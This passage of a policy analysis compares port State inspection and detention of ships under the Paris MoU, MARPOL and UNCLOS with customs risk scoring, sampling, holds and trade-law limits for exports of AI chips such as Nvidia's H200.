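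Black flags also receive an "excess factor", which determines whether their ships get one point or two. The factor is 1 at the Black limit. The Paris MoU then raises the 7% yardstick in steps of three percentage points and recalculates the limit, adding 1 to the factor at each step. Tanzania's limit would be about 55 detentions with a yardstick of 22% (a factor of 6) and about 62 with 25% (a factor of 7). Its 59 detentions are a little over halfway between the two, so its excess factor is 6.55. A factor of 4 or more is "very high risk", a group that also includes Cameroon and Comoros.

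One weakness is that the yardstick has stayed well above the average detention rate. Across all flags, officers detained ships in about 4.0% of inspections over the three years. Liberia's rate was 4.4% and Panama's was 5.9%, yet both flags are on the White list.

### The change of method in 2027

The current lists expire on 6 July 2027. The Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* gives the replacement rule for classification societies, which it calls recognised organisations (ROs), and describes the rule as consistent with the method for flags. A society will rate high if its detention rate is below the overall average, medium if it is at or above the average but less than twice as high, and low if it is at least twice the average.

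If the Paris MoU applies the same cut-offs to flags, the 2023–2025 figures would put Tanzania in the low group and Liberia and Panama in the medium group. Ships flying the Liberian or Panamanian flag accounted for a quarter of the region's inspections in 2025. None of these ships could then be low risk, and the best of them would be due for inspection about once a year instead of every two to three years.

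The new rule is easier to explain, but the published version has no general test for whether a result is due to chance. A register of average quality could land in the high group one year and the medium group the next by luck. For societies with few inspections, the Paris MoU promises separate criteria so that a single detention does not put them on the low list. Small registers complain that the present system keeps them off the White List if they have fewer than 30 inspections. Kuwait had no detentions in 26 inspections, but it cannot appear on the list, so its ships cannot be classed as low risk. The EU directive asks for special attention to fairness towards small fleets.

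Some officials have questioned whether to rank flags. At an IMO workshop, port inspection regimes agreed to consider moving away from the coloured lists and relying more on the profiles of individual ships, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. The Paris MoU's new lists of classification societies will be alphabetical within each group, to show that they are used only to calculate ships' risk profiles. The Tokyo regime will adopt the harmonised method from 1 January 2028.

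The inspection figures support keeping the flag as one factor among several. Ships under Black flags received about 5% of Paris inspections from 2023 to 2025 and accounted for about 20% of detentions. A Black flag is therefore a strong signal, but an officer who inspected only those ships would have missed the other 80% of detentions. A flag's record also depends on where its ships trade. Sierra Leone is Grey in the Paris region, with 10 detentions in 172 inspections, but it is in the low group in the Tokyo MOU's *Flag performance list 2025*, with 163 in 1,197.

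### What customs know before a crate arrives

Customs services also score cargo in advance, using the importer's declaration and the airline's cargo data, but they generally keep their criteria secret. No published scheme applies the ship risk profile to AI chips. The table illustrates what customs could learn about a consignment of servers from the usual data.

| Data | Possible warning sign | Why it may mislead |
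|---|---|---|
| Tariff code | Goods coded as office equipment or spare parts from a company that sells AI servers | AI servers and ordinary servers can share a code |
| Declared value | A price far below the market price for the declared model | Discounts, used goods and sales within a company group |
| Weight | Crates much heavier than the declared goods should be | A smuggler can declare goods of similar weight |
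| Route | A detour through a free trade zone that adds cost and no obvious benefit | Large distributors use the same hubs for honest trade |
| Consignee | A new company, or one with no known data centre or customers | Honest start-ups and cloud companies also begin with no record |
| Licence number | A number that does not match the goods or the buyer | Many destinations need no licence, so a blank may be innocent |

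These data are useful mostly when compared with each other. Suppose an eight-chip server weighs 130 kilograms and sells for $300,000, while an ordinary server weighs 30 kilograms and sells for $9,000. If a smuggler declares the first as the second, it will weigh more than four times what it should. Airlines weigh cargo to load their aircraft safely, so weight is harder to falsify than price. A careful smuggler would avoid the mismatch by declaring a heavy storage server instead.

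The consignee is probably the best predictor of a shipment's risk, because a company's behaviour continues from one shipment to the next. The ship profile gives two points to the management company for the same reason. If officers catch a distributor making a false declaration in March, they can raise the risk score of everything it imports in April, as THETIS does for ships under one manager. They could do the same for exporters, freight companies, and directors who appear in several companies. The Tokyo regime has published quarterly lists of high-performing and under-performing shipping companies since January 2026, and customs services could share such a list among themselves even if they did not publish it.

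Risk profiles would be less reliable for importers than for ships, because a ship keeps its identification number for life, while a smuggler can set up a new importer in days. The low-risk test for ships partly addresses this problem by requiring at least one recent inspection. A customs service could give fast clearance only to consignees whose earlier deliveries it had examined, and treat unknown ones as standard risk at best.

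Licence numbers would be the strongest evidence in some cases and useless in others. An officer who could query a BIS database would learn at once if a number was false, or if the licence covered a different buyer or fewer chips. A mismatch should be treated as an overriding factor and lead to inspection whatever the score. Without access to the database, the officer could not verify the number. And if a middleman ships chips to a country where they need no licence, intending to send them on later, the form can be correct.

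Even good warning signs pick out mostly honest shipments when smuggling is rare. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 server consignments are going to a forbidden buyer, and that a combination of signs appears in 60% of those and 5% of honest ones. The signs would pick out 60 smuggled consignments and 495 honest ones. Officers could examine 60% of the smuggled consignments by inspecting only 5.6% of the traffic, but roughly nine in ten of their inspections would be of honest shipments. Inspections therefore have to be quick, and officers should not treat the signs as proof of smuggling.

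Customs services would also have to guess the weights for each risk factor at first. The Paris MoU publishes the results of about 16,500 inspections a year for download, so researchers can check whether old ships or those run by poorly rated companies do worse in inspections. Chip shipments have no comparable public record.

### Why some checks should be random

Officers should inspect a fixed share of consignments, say 5%, whatever their score, partly because smugglers adapt to scoring. The Paris MoU puts its risk calculator online, which does little harm because owners can lower a ship's score mainly by running it better. A chip smuggler, however, can lower a score without becoming honest, by buying an established company with a clean import record or by sending goods along a busier route. Keeping the scoring method secret slows this down, but smugglers can still learn about it from which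 shipments officers open.

A second reason is that inspections chosen by score can make a bad score look accurate. If officers open only crates from new companies, they will find smuggling only among new companies, and the records will seem to justify the rule. Random checks show what the score misses and give an estimate of the overall problem. If 300 random inspections find nothing, officers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of consignments have a fault that an inspection would reveal.

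Ships need random checks less, because the maximum interval between inspections guarantees that they will be inspected. A low-risk ship that keeps calling at Paris MoU ports becomes Priority I after 36 months, which means it must be inspected. For crates of servers, a random check is the closest substitute for that guarantee.

Random checks make a steady supply of chips harder to smuggle than a single shipment, because the chance of inspection grows with the number of consignments. With 5% random checks, the chance that officers open at least one of k consignments is 1 − 0.95^k. If a buyer splits 1,024 chips into five consignments, the chance is about 23%. If the buyer does this ten times, making 50 consignments, it rises to 92%. These are upper limits on the chance of getting caught, because officers may open a crate without recognising a diversion.

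The share of shipments checked at random should be fixed in advance, and a computer should select them after the importer has filed the declaration. Otherwise busy officers will drop the random checks first, because most find nothing, and a corrupt officer could let a friend's shipment through without inspection.

### How many chips to test

The BIS rule on laboratory tests raises a sampling problem of its own, because it asks for a "representative" sample without fixing the size.

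Suppose a lot of 1,000 chips contains B bad ones, meaning chips that perform better than the exporter declared, and the laboratory draws 60 chips at random. The chance that the first chip is good is (1000 − B)/1000. If it is, the chance that the second is good is (999 − B)/999, because one good chip has left the lot. The same pattern continues for all 60 draws. Multiplying the 60 fractions gives the chance that the laboratory finds no bad chips, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance that it finds at least one.

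If 50 chips are bad, the laboratory finds at least one about 96% of the time. If only 5 are bad, it finds at least one about 27% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 5, it would have to test about 450 chips, nearly half the lot.

The number of chips in the sample matters far more than the percentage of the lot. If 5% of the chips are bad, a sample of 60 gives about a 95% chance of finding one, even in a lot of 10,000. If a rule required laboratories to test 6% of every lot, they would test 600 chips from that lot, which is more than they need, but only 6 from a lot of 100. If 5 of those 100 chips were bad, testing 6 would find a bad one only 27% of the time. BIS would do better to require a result, such as a 95% chance of detecting a lot in which 5% of the chips are bad.

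The calculation also assumes that the laboratory picks each chip independently, but it is convenient to test all eight chips in a server at once. Suppose the lot is 125 servers, and the 56 bad chips are all the chips in seven of them. Testing every chip in eight random servers covers 64 chips but finds a bad one only about 38% of the time. Testing one chip in each of 60 random servers finds one about 99% of the time. The word "representative" in the rule ought to mean that the sample is spread over as many servers as possible.

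A sample of this size suits the fraud the test is meant to catch. An exporter who passes off a faster model as a slower one gains little by doing so for five chips in a thousand, and if the whole lot is mislabelled, testing a single chip is enough. An exporter could still hide five bad chips in every lot, but over ten such lots, the chance that at least one sample contains a bad chip rises to about 95%. That only helps if BIS treats a single bad chip as a reason to examine the exporter's other lots. If the exporter can replace the chip and carry on, it loses almost nothing by cheating on a small scale.

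## Detention, release and protection against abuse

Officers who find something wrong with a ship can respond with anything from a note in a report to a ban from a whole region's ports. Each of these measures costs the owner money, so the treaties that grant these powers also limit their use. Officers have comparable powers over AI chips, but exporters have fewer protections than shipowners.

### From repairs to a ban

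Officers in the Paris region give each defect a code. Code 17 means the crew must fix it before departure, and code 30 means it is serious enough to detain the ship. Lesser defects can wait up to two weeks, or sometimes longer.

Under Article 219 of UNCLOS, the port State must, "as far as practicable", stop a ship from sailing if it breaks international seaworthiness rules and so threatens to pollute. It must let the ship continue as soon as the owner has removed the cause of the violation. As under MARPOL, officers may let the ship go to a repair yard elsewhere. If the ship sails without permission or never arrives at the agreed yard, all EU ports ban it until the owner proves that it meets the rules.

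Repeated detentions also lead to a ban from port, which the Paris rules call refusal of access. A ship under a Black flag is banned after its third detention in 36 months, and a ship under a Grey flag after its third in 24 months. The first ban lasts at least three months, the second 12 and the third 24, and any detention after that makes the ban permanent. For a ban to be lifted, the owner must request it and the ship must pass a new inspection. A banned ship may still enter port in an emergency, because keeping a sinking tanker at sea could cause the pollution the rules are meant to prevent.

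### Who pays for delay

Under the EU's port inspection directive, the owner pays for any inspection that ends in detention, and the ship may not leave until the owner has paid or given a guarantee. The lost time usually costs much more. Most hire contracts stop payment while a ship is detained for its own defects, so if a bulk carrier earns $25,000 a day, a five-day detention would cost its owner $125,000, plus berth fees and the surveyor's bill. If the ship then arrives late for its next cargo, the customer may be able to cancel.

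A new sensor for an oil alarm costs far less than a day's detention, so a sensible owner replaces a faulty one before an officer finds it. But the high cost of delay also lets a dishonest officer extort money from an honest owner, who might well pay a $5,000 bribe to save a day.

### Limits on the port State

Under Article 7 of MARPOL, port States must make all possible efforts to avoid unduly detaining or delaying a ship, and a ship that suffers undue delay has a right to compensation for its losses. Article 232 of UNCLOS makes States liable for enforcement measures that are unlawful or go further than "reasonably required in the light of available information", and requires them to let owners sue in their courts. A State is therefore probably not liable if an officer detains a ship on good evidence that later turns out to be wrong.

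Shipowners find it hard to win compensation for detention. In EU ports, the owner has to prove that the delay was undue. In 1997, Canadian inspectors in Vancouver detained the Malaysian bulk carrier *Lantau Peak* for months over corroded steel in its holds. A trial judge found for the owner in 2004, but the Federal Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2005, partly because the owner had not appealed the inspectors' order as Canadian shipping law allowed.

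Article 226 of UNCLOS applies the clear-grounds rule to pollution investigations, but also lets officers look beyond the documents if these are not enough to confirm or rule out a suspected violation. They may not hold the ship longer than the investigation needs. If they find a violation, they must release the ship promptly once the owner has posted a bond or other reasonable financial security, which the State can draw on if it wins its case. However, if the ship would pose an unreasonable threat to the marine environment, the State may keep it or send it to a repair yard.

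Bonds are useful only if they are affordable, and Article 292 covers disputes about them. If the flag State believes a port State has broken the convention's rules on prompt release, and the two cannot agree on a court within ten days of the detention, the flag State can usually go to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The tribunal considers only the question of release and leaves the alleged offence to the national courts. Its first such case, in 1997, concerned the *Saiga*, the tanker in the later dispute about genuine links. About three weeks after the application, the tribunal ordered Guinea to release the ship. In the *Monte Confurco* case (2000), it cut the bond France had demanded for a fishing vessel from 56.4 million francs to 18 million.

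Prompt release has two weaknesses for an owner. Only the flag State, or someone acting on its behalf, can apply, so an owner whose flag State is slow or indifferent has no access to the tribunal. A national court can also rule out release by confiscating the ship. In the *Tomimaru* case (2007), Russia's highest court rejected the owner's last appeal before the tribunal gave judgment, and the tribunal held that there was no longer anything to release. The tribunal's prompt-release judgments have so far concerned fishing vessels or ships that served them, such as the *Saiga*, which sold them fuel.

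Most owners who dispute a pollution detention use quicker routes. In the EU they can appeal to a national authority or court, but the ship stays detained during the appeal. A Paris MoU panel of officials from three member authorities can also review a detention at the request of the flag State or the classification society, but its opinion does not bind the port State. Under Article 231 of UNCLOS, port States must also promptly notify the flag State of the case and send it the official reports.

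### Holds, licence refusals and seizures

The simplest sanction against a shipment of chips is a hold. American officers can stop an export while they check whether it needs a licence and has one, and they can order an airline to unload a consignment or bring it back.

Refusing a licence stops an export before it starts. BIS regulations require the agency to decide on an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for certain information. Before it refuses, BIS must tell the exporter why and allow 20 days for a reply. The exporter can appeal, but the appeal goes to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary law on court review of agencies, so exporters who sue are mainly limited to constitutional claims and claims that BIS exceeded its powers.

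Officers can seize goods they believe are being exported illegally, and the government can then seek forfeiture, which gives it ownership. The owner can ask for the goods back, often in return for a payment, or file a claim that forces the government to take the case to federal court. A civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. The closest equivalent to a regional ban is a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in any goods under American export controls. BIS can issue a temporary one for up to 180 days and renew it.

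The ship rules separate detention, which ends when the crew has fixed the defect, from penalties for what the owner did. Export controls distinguish the two less clearly. Correcting a typing error in a declaration can free a shipment, but no correction can make a shipment to a prohibited buyer acceptable. In that case, the nearest equivalent to sending a ship for repair is ordering the chips returned to the seller.

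### H200 chips between two gates

Nvidia's H200 had to pass two governments' controls in 2026. Under a BIS rule released in January, exporters to China needed a licence and had to have the chips tested in a laboratory in the United States. The day after BIS released the rule, President Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses are exempt, according to *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. Because Nvidia's chips are made abroad, sending one to an American laboratory on its way to China meant importing it and paying the tariff.

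China's controls were less formal. According to Mayer Brown, Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s in January, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary.

The United States granted the first licence to export H200 chips to China in February. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reports that it was still unclear whether Beijing would let the chips in. By May the United States had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). Yet Nvidia had no revenue from the licences in the quarter to 26 April. In the same quarter a year earlier, it had sold $4.6 billion of data-centre chips from the H200's Hopper generation to China.

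On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a congressional committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to 26 July are consistent with this. Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue, and it had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed. Nvidia blamed Chinese government restrictions, and had taken a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments. It had not been able to pass any of the tariff on to customers.

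Beijing was by then relaxing its position a little. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) described the aim as easing a shortage of computing power for training AI models without giving up self-sufficiency. In August the *Financial Times*, as relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), reported the first substantial deliveries, of about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland. Regulators said they could ship them to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that China's main economic planning agency was approving purchases case by case, and that Hong Kong did not have enough electricity to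 run the chips.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong waiting to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report. That many chips would be worth $15 billion at an assumed $25,000 each, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales of less than $3.3 billion of Hopper chips to China from May to October. Nvidia or its partners may still have owned much of the stock, which would help explain the gap. In August Nvidia was reportedly holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and some of these may be the same chips. The size of the stockpile is uncertain, but Nvidia's filing supports the claim that Beijing was holding back chips that Washington had licensed.

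Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Sales of these chips to China had reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

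The low volumes are therefore weak evidence of how strict the American check was. The Chinese check, which came second, held back far more chips. By the time Beijing refused a shipment, the exporter had already paid for the test and the tariff. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the duty on $2.4 billion of sales was $600 million. Port inspection partly avoids this problem because MARPOL members accept each other's certificates, whereas China has no duty to accept an American test.

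### Safety and trade policy at one gate

The laboratory test has a security purpose, to confirm that a chip is no faster than its licence allows. The tariff has a different purpose, and Mayer Brown concludes that it essentially carries out Trump's announcement, made before either measure existed, that the United States would take 25% of H200 sales to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a chip that must enter the country for testing can be taxed as an import.

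The tariff covers chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, which includes Nvidia's H200. It also covers a second narrow range around AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's older H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its memory bandwidth is only about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so the tariff doesn't apply to it. The tariff may exclude this weaker chip because its limits were based on the products that the government had agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell.

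Some of the licence conditions are also commercial. Exporters must certify that supply in the United States is sufficient, that American customers will face no delays, and that the exports will not use factory capacity needed to supply those customers. Delays for American customers do not affect how dangerous a Chinese buyer is.

Officials' decisions can also depend on the state of trade talks. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, said that President Trump had turned export controls into a "bargaining chip" with China. Reuters had reported a month earlier that the Commerce Department was holding off on restricting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions. Kessler defended his department and stressed enforcement of the existing restrictions. According to three people with knowledge of the matter cited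 in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, he had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. None of this suggests that anyone interfered with a laboratory's results, but politics can affect the decision to grant a licence even when the technical test is honest.

China also had mixed motives for its controls. Reuters attributed the controls to reluctance to depend on American technology, which is partly a security concern, but Beijing also wanted to protect its chipmakers' sales. It reportedly wanted companies to save the H200s for training and run finished models on Chinese processors.

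Port inspection is easier to separate from trade policy because every member enforces the same treaty standards against every flag. Article 227 of UNCLOS forbids discrimination against foreign ships "in form or in fact", and published detention records make bias easier to spot. Chip controls cannot copy that rule because they exist to treat destinations differently, but they could still apply the same treatment to sellers and traders whose goods and buyers carry the same risk. The most practical step would be to let approved laboratories test chips near the factories in Taiwan. The chips would not enter the United States, so testing would no longer trigger a tariff. However, BIS would find a foreign laboratory harder to supervise, and the Treasury would lose the tariff revenue.

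### What trade law allows

The GATT limits border checks in three articles:

- Article V guarantees freedom of transit. A country may not impose "unnecessary delays or restrictions" on goods passing through, unless they break its customs rules. The article excludes the operation of aircraft but expressly covers goods in transit by air, which is how many servers travel.
- Article XI forbids bans, quotas and restrictive licences on both imports and exports. It does not cover tariffs, which other articles limit.
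- Article XXI lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. The action must concern nuclear materials, arms or supplies for a military establishment, or must come in wartime or another emergency in international relations.

American export licences and Chinese import approvals both look like restrictions under Article XI, so each government would probably have to rely on a security exception. In December 2022, China requested consultations at the World Trade Organization over American chip controls.

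World Trade Organization panels have disagreed with governments about how far Article XXI reaches. In 2019 a panel examined Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. Russia argued that the panel could not review a security claim. The panel held that it could, and that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. It found that one did and ruled for Russia. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had stopped working in 2019 because it was blocking new members, so the rulings never took effect.

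A transit country is in a weaker legal position than either of these governments. If officers in Singapore find servers bound for a third country that are falsely described on the customs declaration, they can hold the servers, because Article V does not protect goods that break customs rules. But if the declaration is accurate and the only fault is a missing American licence, Singapore may have no customs offence to rely on. It would need a domestic law that covers the shipment and, if the other country complained, an argument that its own security was at stake.

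### An undue-delay rule for chips

American import law already sets useful deadlines for detaining goods. Customs must decide within five working days of examining goods whether to release or detain them. If it detains them, it must tell the importer why, how long the hold is likely to last and what information would shorten it. If customs has made no final decision after 30 days, the law treats the goods as refused, so the importer can file a protest and then go to court. The deadlines have exceptions and do not apply to exports.

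The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, has weaker rules. Members must promptly tell the carrier or importer when they hold imports for inspection, and must provide a right of appeal against customs decisions. An importer whose goods fail a laboratory test may, on request, get a second test.

No government has an undue-delay rule specifically for AI chips. The table sketches one, as an illustration, beside the rules for ships.

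| Question | Ships | A possible rule for chips |
|---|---|---|
| How long may a hold last? | No longer than the investigation needs | 3 days for papers and serial numbers, up to 30 if a laboratory has to test a server |
| Who must hear about it? | The flag State | The exporter, the buyer and the agency that issued the licence |
| Can money free the goods? | Usually, unless the ship threatens pollution | Only if the buyer's identity is not in doubt |
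| Who pays for an unjustified delay? | The port State | The country that held the goods, even if another country asked it to |
| Who reviews the decision? | National courts, and an international tribunal on release | A court in the country that held the goods |

The last entry in the payment row matters most to transit countries. If the United States asks Malaysia to hold a shipment on a tip that proves false, Malaysia would owe the compensation, so it would have good reason to ask Washington to promise repayment first.

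Bonds work badly for chips because the profit from smuggling can exceed the bond. Reuters reported that eight-chip H200 servers were on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, or roughly $900,000, at the end of October. If a smuggler bought one for $300,000 and posted a $300,000 bond to get it released, they could sell it at that price, lose the bond and still make $300,000. The bond would have to be at least $600,000, twice the purchase price, to remove the profit, and few honest buyers could easily tie up that much money for each server. Officers could instead let the goods be stored in a secure warehouse or returned to the seller.

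When a ship is detained, its flag State receives the notice and can apply to the tribunal on its behalf. With chips, the exporting government may itself have asked for the hold, so the buyer's government would have to take up the case.

### Strict or light gates

The case for strict release conditions is that a wrong release is hard to reverse. A ship released with a missed fault will be inspected again, but a diverted server may not be, and it can be used to train models for years.

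One argument for light checks is that honest traders would bear most of the cost of strict ones. Strict checks may also divert cargo to more lenient airports, and scarcity makes smuggling more profitable. Reuters linked a threefold rise in H200 server prices over a year to limited authorised supply, which had pushed Chinese buyers towards middlemen. Beijing's restrictions contributed to that shortage, so American controls were not the only cause of the price rise.

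Both sides tend to underestimate how much the length of a hold matters. In the last section's example, warning signs flagged 60 smuggled consignments and 495 honest ones. Suppose each consignment contains 1,024 chips that its owner could otherwise rent out for $2 per chip per hour, or about $49,000 a day in total. If officers hold every flagged consignment for two weeks, the honest owners lose about $340 million, or $5.7 million for each smuggled consignment caught. If the check takes three days, the cost falls to about $1.2 million per smuggled consignment, compared with roughly $38 million for the servers in each one.

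Officers could then open many crates, provided they worked quickly. Most of the money for stricter border checks should therefore go on staff who can read serial numbers at the airport, an online licence register available at all hours, and a nearby laboratory with enough power to switch on a server.

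## Pursuing violations committed elsewhere

A ship can pass every check in port even though its crew pumped oil into the open ocean the week before. UNCLOS gives the port State a limited power to punish such a discharge at any distance, but States have seldom used it. The United States, which has not joined UNCLOS, punishes such discharges indirectly, by prosecuting people who bring false oil record books into its ports. Both methods are possible models for dealing with misuse of AI chips abroad.

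### Article 218, paragraph by paragraph

Article 218(1) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a port State investigate a foreign ship for an illegal discharge and, if the evidence warrants it, bring proceedings. The ship must be in port voluntarily, which would exclude one driven in by a storm. The discharge must have taken place outside the port State's own internal waters, territorial sea and exclusive economic zone. It must also have broken applicable international rules, which for oil means MARPOL, so a port State cannot use Article 218 to punish a breach of its own stricter rules.

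A port State that prosecutes a discharge on the high seas does not have to show that the discharge harmed it. König (2002), in *The Enforcement of the International Law of the Sea*, describes the port State in such cases as acting mainly for the international community.

Paragraph 2 makes the power depend on where the discharge took place:

| Place of the discharge | When the port State may prosecute |
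|---|---|
| High seas | Without any request |
| Another State's internal waters, territorial sea or exclusive economic zone | If that State, the flag State or a State that the discharge damaged or threatened asks for it, or if the pollution has reached or is likely to reach the port State's own waters |
| The port State's own waters | Under Article 220 instead |

If a ship pumps out oily waste 100 nautical miles west of Ireland and then calls at Rotterdam, Dutch prosecutors would normally have to wait for a request from Ireland or the flag State. They could act without a request if the ship had discharged the waste 250 nautical miles from any coast.

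Under paragraph 3, a port State must comply "as far as practicable" with another State's request to investigate a discharge that the requesting State believes took place in its waters or damaged them. It must do the same for requests from the flag State, wherever the discharge happened. Under paragraph 4, the port State must send its investigation records to the flag State or the coastal State on request. If the discharge was in the coastal State's waters, that State can also ask the port State to suspend its case. If the case is suspended, the port State sends the evidence and any bond to the coastal State and cannot continue the case itself.

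### The flag State's right to take over

Article 228 lets the flag State take over a prosecution for a violation committed outside the port State's territorial sea. If the flag State brings corresponding charges within six months of the start of the port State's case, the port State must suspend that case. The flag State must later supply a full dossier and the records of its proceedings. When the flag State's proceedings end, the port State must drop its case and, once its costs have been paid, release the bond.

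The flag State loses this right if the case involves major damage to the coastal State, or if the flag State has "repeatedly disregarded" its duty to enforce the international rules against its ships. UNCLOS does not define "repeatedly". Fanø (2019), in *Enforcement of the 2020 sulphur limit for marine fuels*, suggests calculating repeated disregard for each flag State, based partly on the principles behind the White, Grey and Black lists. Those lists count detentions, however, and a flag State with well-kept ships may still never prosecute a polluter.

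Fanø, a regulatory manager at the shipping company Maersk who used to enforce MARPOL for the Danish government, also argues that a port State may resume its case if the flag State never sends the dossier or imposes too weak a penalty. Article 228 does not state that right, so a flag State could dispute it.

The port State has three years from the violation to start a case. It cannot start one if another State has already done so, unless the flag State's right to take over applies. A flag State may also punish the owner under its own law after another State has acted.

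Article 230 limits the penalty to a fine if the violation took place beyond the territorial sea, so an engineer who orders a discharge in mid-ocean cannot go to prison in an Article 218 case. Even inside the territorial sea, a court can imprison someone only for a wilful and serious act of pollution.

The size of the fine therefore matters. Fanø reports that fines for breaking the sulphur limits on ships' fuel were often between $10,000 and $50,000. Before a stricter limit took effect in 2020, one forecast put the saving from burning non-compliant fuel at up to $700,000 per voyage between Asia and Europe. An owner who saved that much and paid a $50,000 fine every time would still gain $650,000 per voyage. If officers caught one such voyage in ten, the fine would have to exceed $7 million to make cheating unprofitable on average.

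### Why States rarely use it

Ringbom (2023) writes in *Vessel-Source Pollution* that Article 218 has been "sparingly used in practice". He adds that it gained new prominence when the EU adopted Directive 2005/35, under which member States apply it collectively.

Skuld's *Discharge of oily substances*, an undated note from a marine insurer, describes a case in which the Dutch public prosecutor fined a shipowner for discharging bilge water in the Mediterranean through a separator that had no alarm or automatic stopping device. Dutch regulations on Overheid.nl, the government's website, apply to foreign ships on the high seas and in other States' waters where Article 218 covers the discharge.

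The Mediterranean is one of MARPOL's "special areas", where discharge rules are stricter. According to OSPAR's *North Sea Manual on Maritime Pollution Offences*, a guide for prosecutors and investigators, a ship of at least 400 tons needs the alarm and stopping device to discharge any bilge water in a special area, while elsewhere only ships of 10,000 tons or more need them. The same discharge from a ship under 10,000 tons might therefore have been legal in the middle of the Atlantic.

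The breach was probably easy to prove without a seawater sample. An officer in a Dutch port could see that the alarm was missing, and the record book should have shown where the crew had used the separator.

Most illegal discharges are harder to prove. A slick spreads and breaks up within days, while the ship may take weeks to reach a port willing to act. A satellite image can show oil on the water, but investigators must still connect the oil to a particular ship and show that the discharge broke the limit. Ringbom expects better remote monitoring to increase demand for action in port.

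König gives three other reasons for the lack of cases. Port States have no duty to prosecute, and they seldom spend money on officers and equipment unless their own interests are at stake. Developing countries often lack the means. Ports also fear losing traffic to neighbours with laxer controls. The EU's common rules reduce this fear within Europe, because a ship cannot escape them by choosing Antwerp over Rotterdam.

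The flag State's right to take over cases also discourages port States from prosecuting. A port State could spend months gathering evidence, only for the flag State to take the case and impose a small fine. Few governments want a dispute with the flag State over oil that never came near their own coast.

### Does "discharge" include exhaust gas?

Article 218 covers "any discharge", and lawyers disagree about whether that includes air pollution. The question became more important in 2020, when MARPOL's global limit on sulphur in ships' fuel fell from 3.5% to 0.5%. A large ship has several fuel tanks, so it could burn cheap high-sulphur fuel on the high seas and switch to clean fuel before reaching port.

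The Dutch legal scholar Erik Molenaar relies on a rule in MARPOL's annex on air pollution. The rule, which Fanø quotes, applies the international law on ship pollution, including the law on enforcement, to the annex "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes). Molenaar concludes that "discharge" in UNCLOS should include emissions when the annex is involved. Ringbom has reached the same conclusion for Article 218.

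Fanø also wants Article 218 to cover emissions, but thinks the argument that "discharge" includes them would fail in court. The annex had 94 parties when he wrote and UNCLOS had 168, so he doubts that the annex can change the meaning of UNCLOS. The argument would also extend "discharge" in other articles where the wider meaning does not fit, such as one that lists oil and other noxious substances. It might also break the principle that criminal offences must be clearly defined.

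Fanø relies instead on the ordinary meaning of the words. Dictionaries define "discharge" to include the release of gas, and MARPOL's own definition includes "emitting". The air pollution annex uses "discharge" for releases of ozone-depleting gases. Fanø also points to the *Bosphorus Queen* case (2018), in which the EU's Court of Justice read the word "any" broadly in another article of UNCLOS.

The structure of UNCLOS is a difficulty for both arguments, because the convention deals with pollution through the atmosphere separately, in Articles 212 and 222. Article 222 requires States to enforce their rules in their own airspace and on ships flying their flag, but does not mention ports. Fanø's demand for clearly written offences also weakens his case, since an owner facing a $7 million fine could object that its liability depended on a dictionary definition.

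IMO has made the dispute less important by changing the offence. Since March 2020, a ship without an approved exhaust-cleaning system may not carry high-sulphur fuel for use on board. Officers can sample any tank, and if they find such fuel, the ship is breaking the rule in port, so they no longer need to prove what it burned at sea.

### How far port powers reach

Article 218 is an express exception to the flag State's exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas. Lawyers disagree about what a port State may punish without such an exception.

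Kopela, in *Port-state Jurisdiction, Extraterritoriality and the Protection of Global Commons*, infers from the article's reference to international rules that it gives no power to punish high-seas discharges that break only national rules. Under the "effects doctrine", a State may sometimes regulate conduct abroad that causes substantial harm at home. Kopela reports that Ted McDorman, who wrote one of the main commentaries on the article, argues that States joining UNCLOS accept a limit on that power in exchange for the article's power, which does not depend on harm.

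Molenaar adds that a State's right to close its ports does not by itself allow it to punish whatever a visiting ship did elsewhere. The State still needs a recognised link to the conduct, such as the offender's nationality or a treaty.

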